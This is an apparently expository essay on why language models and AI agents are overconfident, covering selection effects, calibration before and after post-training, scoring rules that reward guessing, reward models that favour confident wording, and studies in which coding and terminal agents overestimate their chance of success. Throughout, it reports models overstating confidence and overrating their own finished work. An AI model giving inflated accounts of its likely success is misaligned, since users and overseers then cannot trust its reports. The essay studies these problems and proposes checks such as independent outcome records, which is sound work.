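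Wilkins and Griffiths call an argument that links true belief to success a "Milvian bridge", after the battle that Constantine is traditionally said to have won because his Christian beliefs were true. They find such a bridge for everyday beliefs about the physical world. They find none for religious beliefs, because the leading explanations of how these beliefs evolved don't depend on whether the beliefs are true. For scientific beliefs, they find an indirect bridge. Our ancestors didn't survive by understanding quantum mechanics, but scientists can justify their methods and conclusions using abilities that evolution did select for accuracy.

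The argument gives less reason to trust self-assessment. Wilkins and Griffiths cite a review by Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett, who concluded that the most plausible case of evolution favoring false beliefs is people's unrealistically positive view of themselves.

Selection for success in training is a reason to trust a model on a new task only if what earned reward in training also leads to success on that task. A developer can inspect the grader to see what earned reward, whereas evolutionary theorists have to infer what natural selection favored. If the grader ran each program the model wrote against thorough tests, high reward is a reason to trust the model to write similar programs that work. If no test measured how easy the programs were to maintain, high reward is a much weaker reason to trust the model's opinion about that.

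A model may also learn to report anything suspicious if its developer penalizes missed bugs more heavily than false alarms. Its reports will still carry information, but a user shouldn't assume that each reported bug is probably real.

Training often gives no direct reason to trust a model's stated confidence. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model earns the same reward whether it calls the answer 55% or 99% likely to be right. Such training can justify trust in the model's answers, but not in the probabilities it attaches to them. Training could still help indirectly. If it makes the model good at statistics, the model could analyze its own results and correct them for selection, though like a scientist, it would need good data.

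### Why the survivors succeed

Scientific realists argue that our best theories could hardly predict so well unless they were at least roughly true. In a 1980 passage quoted in *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument*, Bas van Fraassen answers that selection explains this success without a miracle. In his analogy, mice run from their enemies because species that couldn't cope with them died out, and current theories succeed because scientists dropped the ones that failed. Deployed models have good scores for much the same reason.

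Jarrett Leplin objected that this explains why we have successful theories without explaining why any particular theory succeeds. Wimbledon's tough qualifying rules explain why the finalists are great players, but not why a particular finalist plays so well, since that player qualified by being great. Philip Kitcher added that biologists ask what made the surviving organisms fit, in addition to saying that the fittest survived.

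Wray (2018), in *But Can the Anti-Realist Explain the Success of Science?*, defends van Fraassen's explanation. *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* defends it differently, arguing that someone who can explain why we have successful theories needn't explain each one's success, which could be a coincidence. In its main example, a customer asks a company for a psychic and secretly picks a number from 000 to 999. Clara names the number correctly. The customer then learns that the company had asked 100,000 people and picked Clara at random from those who got it right. About 100 people would have guessed the number by luck, so the customer suspects that Clara did too.

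As with models trained using one recipe, the number of guessers matters only if their abilities are linked. If each guesser independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being psychic, about ten psychics and 100 lucky guessers would have named the number. Clara would have a 9% chance of being psychic, the same as if she had been the only person asked. But if all the guessers are psychic or none are, her success is practically no evidence that she is psychic.

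The explanation for a success matters most for predicting what happens next. If Clara was lucky, she has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming a second number correctly. The paper acknowledges that scientific theories are different, because they have succeeded repeatedly and correctly predicted new observations. A developer who knows only that a model survived selection can't tell how much of its success will continue, but knowing how the model succeeds would help. The small model that learned which of two methods suits which arithmetic puzzle should also solve new puzzles that call for those methods, but its record is little evidence that it can solve puzzles that need a third.

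### Checks that escape the circle

Roxanne could check her gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. Titelbaum observes that philosophers have said very little about what makes such a check independent. A useful check on an agent has to be able to show that the agent was wrong, and the check's errors shouldn't have the same causes as the agent's.

Outcomes recorded by someone else usually meet both conditions. A bank can record whether a payment arrived, a customer can report whether a repair worked, and a programmer can write tests without seeing the agent's code. The agent should state its prediction before it learns the outcome, so it can't reinterpret a failure as what it intended. The record should include the failures. The tasks should also be fresh, just as the customer should ask Clara for a second number.

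A second copy of the same model is a much weaker check, because it probably makes the same mistakes. A different model may make them too if the same automatic judge supplied the rewards for both. The different model's approval is stronger evidence if people have already compared its verdicts with real outcomes to measure how often it approves wrong answers.

The agent still has to interpret the results, just as someone has to look at Alston's photograph. But reading a report of 17 successes out of 20 is far easier than judging 20 solutions. Others can also separately test how well the agent interprets results, by giving it records they have already analyzed and comparing its conclusions with theirs.

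## How training makes language models overconfident

Even after a model adjusts its track record to account for selection, it still needs an initial estimate of how likely its answer to a new question is to be right. The same training produces both the answer and this estimate, and several features of training raise the estimate.

Researchers measure a model's confidence in two main ways. *Token probability* is the probability the model assigns to an answer while generating its tokens, which are words or word fragments. *Stated confidence* is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "70%" or "fairly high". Users usually see only stated confidence. The two can disagree because stated confidence is itself generated text. A model can give an answer a token probability of 99% and then write that it is 60% sure.

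### Calibration before post-training

Pretraining tends to calibrate token probabilities. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose only two words can come next in a certain kind of sentence, and the model gives the first a probability of 90% although it appears 60% of the time. The average penalty is 0.98. Lowering the probability to 60% would cut the average to 0.67, the minimum.

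Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that if scaling a whole group of a model's probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty, training could still easily improve the model. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that the model was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

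A calibrated model can still make many mistakes. If it has never seen a person's birthday, it can spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. This is perfectly calibrated, but any date it generates will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a rough lower limit on the error rate for facts that, like birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

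### Six models before and after post-training

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The questions came from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The researchers ran the post-trained versions with and without the chat format, the markers that separate a user's turns from the model's.

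They first recorded the token probabilities of the letters A to D. Then they showed the model each option separately and measured the model's confidence in three ways. One was the token probability of "true" when a prompt asked whether the answer was correct. For the other two, the model stated a percentage or chose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table averages their results over the six models. All columns after the second show expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better.

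| Version | Accuracy | Probability of the letter | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.1% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Post-trained, no chat format | 71.8% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Post-training raised accuracy by about 4 points and tripled the calibration error of the letter probabilities. The chat format increased the error a little more. The error rose in all six pairs of models, but by very different amounts. With the chat format, it went from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model.

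The pretrained models were also overconfident when asked to state their confidence. One option in four is correct, so underconfidence can contribute at most 0.25 to the calibration error. The pretrained models' average error for stated percentages was 0.39, so at least 0.14 of it came from overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, citing earlier work, suggest that models may be copying the way people express certainty in writing. Post-training seems to create most of the error in the letter probabilities, but it only worsens an existing error in stated confidence.

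The first ECE column isn't directly comparable with the others. Its letter probabilities come from a single distribution, so they can't total more than 100%, whereas a model that rates each option separately can give all four a high rating. The models often did so, even though only one option could be right. Their average confidence in the four options totaled between 135% and 315%, depending on the method and on how the prompt presented the answer.

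This comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't show how much of the miscalibration came from reinforcement learning. Post-training also includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which Zhu and colleagues identified instruction tuning and machine-written training data as the main causes of miscalibration.

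### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model trusts an answer more when the answer seems to be its own. They showed each model a question and an answer, and changed only whether the answer appeared in the user's turn or the model's. On MMLU, placing it in the model's turn raised confidence by an average of 16 points when measured by the probability of "true", 18 points when measured by stated percentages and 27 points when measured by stated phrases. Calibration error rose by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26, respectively. The effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35 points for the larger Qwen model.

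Some extra confidence could be reasonable. A model usually gives an answer because it assigned that answer a high probability, so an answer's presence in the model's own turn is some evidence that it is right. In the MMLU test this evidence was misleading, because the researchers put all four options in the model's turn, one after another, including those it would never have chosen. This setup probably exaggerates the effect.

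However, the effect also appeared on open questions, which have no list of options to plant. Average confidence was 8 to 20 points higher for answers in the model's turn, and calibration was worse, on GSM8K word problems, a test of common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without the options. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, showed increases of 8, 11 and 22 points on MMLU for the three methods.

A tendency to agree with the user would have produced the opposite result. The finding also suggests a simple remedy, which is to copy the model's answer into a user's turn before asking how likely it is to be right. This reduced overconfidence without retraining, although average confidence in the four options still added up to more than 100%. An agent that grades its work in the same conversation where it did the work does not get this benefit.

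### Why guessing pays

Many tests and training rewards give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and saying "I don't know" scores none, so the model does best by always guessing.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, a model whose answer has probability p of being right expects

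p − (1 − p) × L

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, answering raises a model's expected score only when its probability of being correct is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, a question is worth answering only if that probability is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t first, stating it in the question, and setting the penalty to t / (1 − t).

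| Penalty for an error | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score at 10% | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Nearly all prominent tests grade answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten and found that nine did this. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

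Pass-or-fail scoring favors models that guess. In reinforcement learning, it strengthens lucky guesses but never strengthens "I don't know" responses. It also affects which candidate model a developer keeps. Suppose two candidates can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions. On the remaining 400, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 40 right. The second wins by 64% to 60%, even though it gave 360 false answers and the first gave none.

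*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

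They also tested a simple safeguard on four commercial models. Each model answered twice and compared its answers, and the system withheld the answer if the two differed. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy and the score with a 1-point penalty.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
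| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from the fourth. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer selecting on accuracy would reject it.

Explaining the scoring rule to the models wasn't enough to stop them from guessing. When the prompt described a rule equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. With a 3-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%, and a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right. The models were therefore overconfident in deciding when to answer, whatever their token probabilities or stated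 confidence would have been.

A model could guess without being overconfident by admitting that its answer is probably wrong. But pass-or-fail reward does nothing to correct a model that overstates its confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with three small models in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. During reinforcement learning, the models stated their confidence along with each answer. Some runs rewarded only correctness, while others also scored the stated confidence against the result. The models rewarded only for correctness generally ended up the most overconfident. The one exception was a model that produced many badly formatted answers. Because the runs differed only in the reward, the experiment shows that the choice of reward affects stated confidence. It doesn't show how much of the overconfidence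 existed before reinforcement learning, and Tan and colleagues cite two earlier papers that found pretrained models overconfident.

### Probability concentrates on one answer

Pass-or-fail reward changes token probabilities more directly. Suppose a model can narrow a certain kind of question down to two answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. A calibrated model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If it samples its answers from those probabilities, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 60% of the time.

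Reinforcement learning for accuracy therefore favors always giving the first answer. The model's accuracy rises by 8 points, but it now gives a token probability of 100% to answers that are right 60% of the time, so its calibration error goes from 0 to 0.40. The token probability now describes only what the model will do, not how likely the answer is to be right. A chess player who always plays the move she thinks best is just as predictable, even when she is unsure about the move. The model could still state its confidence correctly as 60% if training had taught it to.

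Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, describe the extreme case mathematically. A trajectory is a complete response, including the reasoning. For a single question, the expected reward is the total probability of all the correct trajectories:

expected reward = sum of π(y) over all correct trajectories y

Here π(y) is the probability that the model produces trajectory y. A model gets the highest possible reward, 1, whether it puts all its probability on one correct trajectory or divides it among ten correct ones. Because the reward is the same either way, training can end with all the probability on a single trajectory unless the developer adds something to the objective that favors variety.

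Extreme confidence on the training questions would be harmless if the model never saw any others. Ma and colleagues argue that this confidence carries over to similar questions, because a small change in a question changes the model's probabilities only slightly but can change the right answer completely. For example, a model that has learned the solution to a counting problem may still be almost certain of that solution after someone changes a condition in the problem and makes the solution wrong.

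*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) offers an explanation for why training moves towards such concentration. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, so responses that are already likely come up most often. When they earn a positive reward, the update makes them even more likely. The update also affects responses to other prompts, and how much depends on how similarly the model represents those prompts internally. In two small models, the average similarity between the representations of different examples was 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. Raising a word's probability in one context therefore tends to raise it in many others.

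This would explain why models become more confident, but they become overconfident only if their accuracy doesn't rise to match. In the random-reward experiment by Clay and colleagues, the model's wording became slightly more certain while its accuracy collapsed.

### Measurements of entropy and overconfidence

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Researchers call a steep fall in entropy during training *entropy collapse*.

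Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems and studied how its token probabilities changed. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to the tokens in its correct responses than to those in its incorrect ones. Training raised the probabilities in both and narrowed the gap. The model therefore became more confident in its wrong responses, and its confidence became less useful for telling right responses from wrong ones.

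They then changed the training objective to reward or penalize entropy. A penalty, which speeds up the collapse, made both problems worse. A small reward for entropy reduced them, and a larger one reduced them more. All of these runs started from the same model, so the experiment isolates reinforcement learning from the rest of post-training. The results suggest that entropy collapse contributes to overconfidence. But they tested only one model, and they compared token probabilities between right and wrong responses instead of checking them against success rates.

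Accuracy could improve without the collapse in entropy. In a run that kept entropy near its starting level, the model became more accurate on the 2024 AIME competition than in a run without this control. Jin and colleagues also found that the collapse came mainly from making the tokens in above-average attempts more likely, rather than from making those in below-average attempts less likely. The collapse was worse when the training problems were less varied.

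Ma and colleagues likewise compared one model, Qwen3-8B, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on AIME problems rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured with a version of ECE that counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.31 to 0.36. Most of the overconfidence was therefore there before the run began. This doesn't show how overconfident pretraining alone makes a model, because Qwen3-8B's developer had already post-trained it.

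### Reward models that prefer confident answers

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether an essay is good or advice is sensible. For tasks like writing essays and giving advice, developers often ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. The reward model's scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

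*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models often favored highly confident responses, correct or not. Training with these reward models made the language models overconfident.

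Even a mild preference for confident answers can have a large effect. A common kind of reward model sets the difference between two responses' scores equal to the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first. If people shown two versions of the same answer choose the more confident one 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the confident version scores 0.41 higher. A language model can then gain 0.41 on every answer by dropping its hedges, even when the answer is wrong.

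A reward model of this kind raises stated confidence, which pass-or-fail reward only fails to correct. It can also affect token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite Xiao and colleagues, who attribute miscalibration to "preference collapse", in which optimizing for people's preferences leads a model to neglect other answers that might be correct.

### Training data without failures

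The overconfidence can also come from the data. If an agent is fine-tuned only on its successful attempts, its training data contains many risky steps that worked and few that didn't.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) studies a similar problem in self-driving cars. A driving world model takes a camera image and a planned path and generates a video of what will happen next. Most of these models learn from recordings of ordinary driving, which almost never contain a crash. When a dangerous situation does appear, it nearly always ends safely, usually because the driver brakes or swerves in time.

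The researchers took 100 dashcam scenes that had ended in a collision and gave each model the view from about half a second before impact, along with the path the car actually took. The existing models Vista and GEM generated collisions in 9% and 12% of the scenes. A new model, which had also learned from accident videos, generated collisions in 86%. In nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes, Vista and GEM avoided the collision by making the car leave its given path or by keeping it from closing in on the other vehicle. In some of the remaining scenes, the other vehicle vanished.

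A model that predicted collisions everywhere would also do well on this test, so the researchers tried 50 clips of uneventful driving from the same video collection. Vista and GEM each generated a false collision in 2% of them, and the new model did so in 8%. Vista therefore generates a safe future for 98% of the safe clips, but it also does so for 91% of the scenes that end in a collision. Its prediction of safety is weak evidence, since it is only 1.08 times as likely for a safe clip as for a collision scene. The new model predicts safety for 92% of the safe clips and 14% of the collision scenes, a ratio of 6.6 to 1.

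The difference also affected braking decisions. In six trials, a research van approached a dummy pedestrian, and each model's predictions determined whether to brake or drive on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model's predictions led to braking at every decision point, compared with only 30% for Vista's. Before the dummy moved, the new model's predictions led to unnecessary braking at 10% of decision points, while Vista's led to none.

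Accident videos may not account for the whole improvement, because the new model also had a training objective that emphasized other road users, and its accident videos came from the same collection as the test scenes, though from different recordings. The study is about predicting traffic, so it is only indirect evidence about language models that learn from their own successful attempts. An agent can at least learn about failures from its pretraining text, while Vista and GEM had hardly any collisions to learn from. A memory that stores only successes could create a similar gap after training.

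### When selection favors overconfidence itself

In most of these cases, overconfidence is a side effect of rewarding something else. The political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler showed in a 2011 paper, *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, that selection can also favor it directly. In their model, two individuals want the same resource, and each claims it if they believe they are stronger. If only one claims it, they get it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger one wins. Overconfident individuals sometimes start fights they will lose, but they also win resources that a stronger rival was too cautious to claim. They found that overconfidence spreads when individuals are unsure of each other's strength and the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting.

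A simplified version shows why the cost matters. Suppose the resource is worth 10 points, and rivals are equally strong on average and can only guess who is stronger. An unbiased individual then claims the resource half the time, and a very overconfident one always claims it.

| Cost of a fight | Rivals | Average gain, unbiased | Average gain, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unbiased | 3.25 | 6.5 |
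| 2 | Overconfident | 1.5 | 3 |
| 8 | Unbiased | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 8 | Overconfident | −1.5 | −3 |

When fights are cheap, overconfidence is better against either kind of rival. When they are expensive, it is better only while it is rare.

The advantage comes from claiming the resource, not from the false belief. An individual that knew it had a 50% chance of winning a fight could weigh that against the harm it risked. It could then claim the resource as often as an overconfident individual when fights do little harm, and hold back when they do a lot. Selection favors the false belief only if the belief controls the behavior, as in Johnson and Fowler's model, or if displaying confidence brings its own reward.

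A pass-or-fail test scores a wrong answer no worse than a blank one, so it favors attempting every question. A model can do that and still report honestly that it is unsure. But when people compare answers and vote for the one they prefer, confident wording can itself attract votes.

Whether confident wording helps an answer win votes depends on how often voters notice mistakes. Suppose it raises the answer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points if voters notice no error, and lowers it by 30 points if they do. If voters notice errors in 10% of answers, confident wording gains an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30, or 6 points. If they notice errors in 30%, it loses an average of 2 points. Overconfidence would have the greatest advantage on tasks where mistakes are hard to spot. A developer who used such votes to choose between two equally accurate variants would tend to release the more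 overconfident one.

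## How well models predict their own success

Researchers can measure an agent's overconfidence directly by asking it how likely it is to succeed at a task, letting it try, and comparing the forecast with the result. With good forecasts, an agent could decline tasks it would probably fail, stop or ask for help halfway through, and tell the user at the end whether to check the result. Most of the experiments use programming tasks, because automatic tests can check whether a program works.

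### Forecasts before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each task in one attempt, without solving it yet, and warned that failing later would be "a very costly mistake". The model attempted the task separately. The researchers switched off the hidden reasoning that some models do before they answer, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

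Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning. Most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones and seemed better at predicting which tasks they would solve, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models were also worse at predicting this than several of the Llama and GPT models.

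In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested three models on longer tasks, which an agent completes by typing commands into a terminal. GLM-5.2 is a large open model. Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B are small enough to run on a consumer device, and Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success five times after reading only the task description, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the model's success rate over repeated attempts.

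| Model | Success, easier set | Overconfidence, easier set | Success, harder set | Overconfidence, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

The models' forecasts were wrong in their overall level, but they reflected most of the difference in difficulty between the two sets. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by 24 points on the harder set, and its average forecast fell by about 22.

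The models were also poor at accounting for their own ability. On the easier set, the three models' average forecasts were about 86%, 77% and 80%, a range of 9 points, while their success rates differed by 31 points. On one task from the harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. GLM-5.2 may be better calibrated largely because it succeeds often enough to come close to a forecast that weaker models also make.

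### Forecasts before and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared forecasts made at different stages of the same tasks. They randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent must change a real software project. The changes average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success.

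Before the work, this second agent could read the project but not run or change anything. After the work, it could also read the finished patch (the proposed code changes), but it still couldn't run the tests. In a third version, it was prompted to search the patch for bugs before giving an estimate. Some of the average forecasts below are calculated from the published gaps, so they may be off by a point.

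| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Forecast after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

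The models erred mostly by overestimating their chance of success. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful attempts put it below 30%.

These forecasts were so poor that a crude track record would have been more useful. Each model's best Brier score came from the search for bugs: 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Forecasting each model's actual success rate for every task would have scored 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. An agent wouldn't know that rate exactly, but an estimate could still help. If selection had inflated Claude's record by 20 points, so that it forecast 47% for every task, it would still have scored 0.24.

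All three models discriminated slightly better before the work than after it, although the second agent had less information beforehand. The difference may be due to chance. With 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. If the two kinds of forecast were equally good, the forecasts made before the work would still score higher for all three models about one time in eight.

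Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecast chance of success before the work was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an option in another program. The reviewer raised its estimate to 82% after reading a patch that looked sensible, but the patch failed.

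Favoritism towards the model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT estimated an average 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, but Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. GPT's patches work more often, so there was some reason for both models to rate them higher.

Asking several models wouldn't have helped much either. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those. They agreed so often because they nearly always predicted success.

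### Searching for bugs, or correcting the numbers

The search for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, at about twice the cost ($0.52 per task instead of $0.23). Overconfidence may have fallen because the reviewer found real faults and lowered its estimates for the bad patches, or because the prompt made it more pessimistic about every patch.

GPT's estimates fell by nearly the same amount whether or not the patch worked, by an average of 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for patches that didn't. Lowering every estimate equally can't help anyone tell good patches from bad ones. It improved GPT's calibration only because the estimates had been too high.

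*Platt scaling* does this job better. It uses tasks with known results to fit an S-shaped curve that converts each raw forecast x into a probability:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Platt scaling chooses the numbers a and b so that the corrected probabilities fit the results as closely as possible. GPT's forecasts after the work were 39 points too high. A reviewer told to look for bugs had no access to this figure, and its forecasts were about 12 points lower. Platt scaling uses the results, so it can remove the whole gap. The expected calibration error was 0.01 with Platt scaling and 0.30 with the search for bugs.

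The figure on new tasks may be worse than 0.01, because Kaddour and colleagues don't say whether they fitted the curve on separate tasks. Platt scaling also doesn't improve discrimination. With a positive b, it keeps the forecasts in the same order, so GPT's AUROC would still be 0.58.

Looking for bugs may have helped the other two models more. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. A correction based only on the original estimate can't produce a difference like that. One of the failed patches was a one-line change that added a field to a search query. A reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, but the reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the field from the results, and gave it 25%. With so few successful patches, though, neither model's difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for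 Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

Suvarna and colleagues tested the same skill by asking models to score 32 attempts at each terminal task, all made by Qwen3.5-9B. On the easier set, picking at random would have given a working solution 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have found one 85% of the time. The attempt that Qwen3.5-9B scored highest worked 54% of the time, compared with 65% for the one GLM-5.2 scored highest. On one of the harder tasks, only one of the 32 attempts had worked. Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of them as successes, while GLM-5.2 picked the one that worked.

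### Confidence during a task

Barkan and colleagues also tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of repairs to real software. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a short program. After each call, the test software reported how many the agent had used and prompted it to estimate its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the agent in its instructions that they were testing its estimates, not its programming.

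For most models, the estimates did not improve as the agents got to know the task, although the researchers had expected them to. All of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Only four models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their work than after the first tool call. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

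The Sonnet models' discrimination rose and then fell. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which at first helped distinguish those tasks from the ones they failed. Then it slowly rose on the tasks they were failing too, until their discrimination was worse than when they started.

Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend in confidence. They stopped the log of each attempt at 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps and asked the second agent for a forecast. The average forecast fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. The falling confidence did little to separate successes from failures, since average confidence in the attempts that would succeed stayed within 5 points of confidence in those that would fail. Claude's forecasts fell slightly further on the successes, by 46 points compared with 38 for the failures.

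Both teams used Claude and GPT models on software repairs, so the kind of work can't explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. The models and task difficulty differed, and so did the forecaster. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, which may have judged each step favorably as it finished. Kaddour and colleagues asked an outsider to judge an unfinished job and prompted it to look for signs of confusion. At the 75% mark, the outsider gave Claude's attempts only a 17% chance of success, but reviewers of the finished patches gave them 61%. Much of the earlier doubt probably arose because the work was incomplete.

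Who makes the forecast can't be the whole explanation. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open models difficult research questions to answer by searching the web. Like Barkan and colleagues, they asked the working agent for its confidence after every step. Average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end. The success rate was 31%.

| Study | Who forecasts | Average confidence during the task | Discrimination during the task |
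|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues, Sonnet models | The working agent | Rises | Rises, then falls below its starting level |
| Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | A separate agent reading the log | Falls from 58% to 17% | AUROC falls from 0.62 to 0.52 |
| Li and colleagues, research questions | The working agent | Falls from 77% halfway to 65% at the end | AUROC rises from about 0.60 halfway to 0.85 at the end |

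A rise or fall in average confidence is weak evidence of whether the forecasts are useful. Confidence fell in both of the last two rows, but in the study by Li and colleagues it ended much lower on the failures than on the successes. To isolate the effect of who makes the forecast, researchers would have to ask the working agent and an outsider about the same attempts at the same moments.

Li and colleagues think early forecasts failed on their research questions because the agents kept changing direction. Agents announced a new approach at least once in 87% of attempts on the BrowseComp questions, and 8.5 times per attempt on average. Low confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon does little to predict whether its final answer will be correct. Confidence predicted success much better after the last change of direction.

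The agents changed direction less often on terminal tasks, where a command can alter files and so limit what the agent can do next. Halfway through those tasks, the three models Li and colleagues tested had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. An agent's early doubts may therefore deserve more attention when its actions are hard to undo.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) distinguishes between predicting that the whole attempt will succeed and being confident that the current step is correct. An agent may be sure of its current step without any reason to think it will complete the task.

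### Newer models

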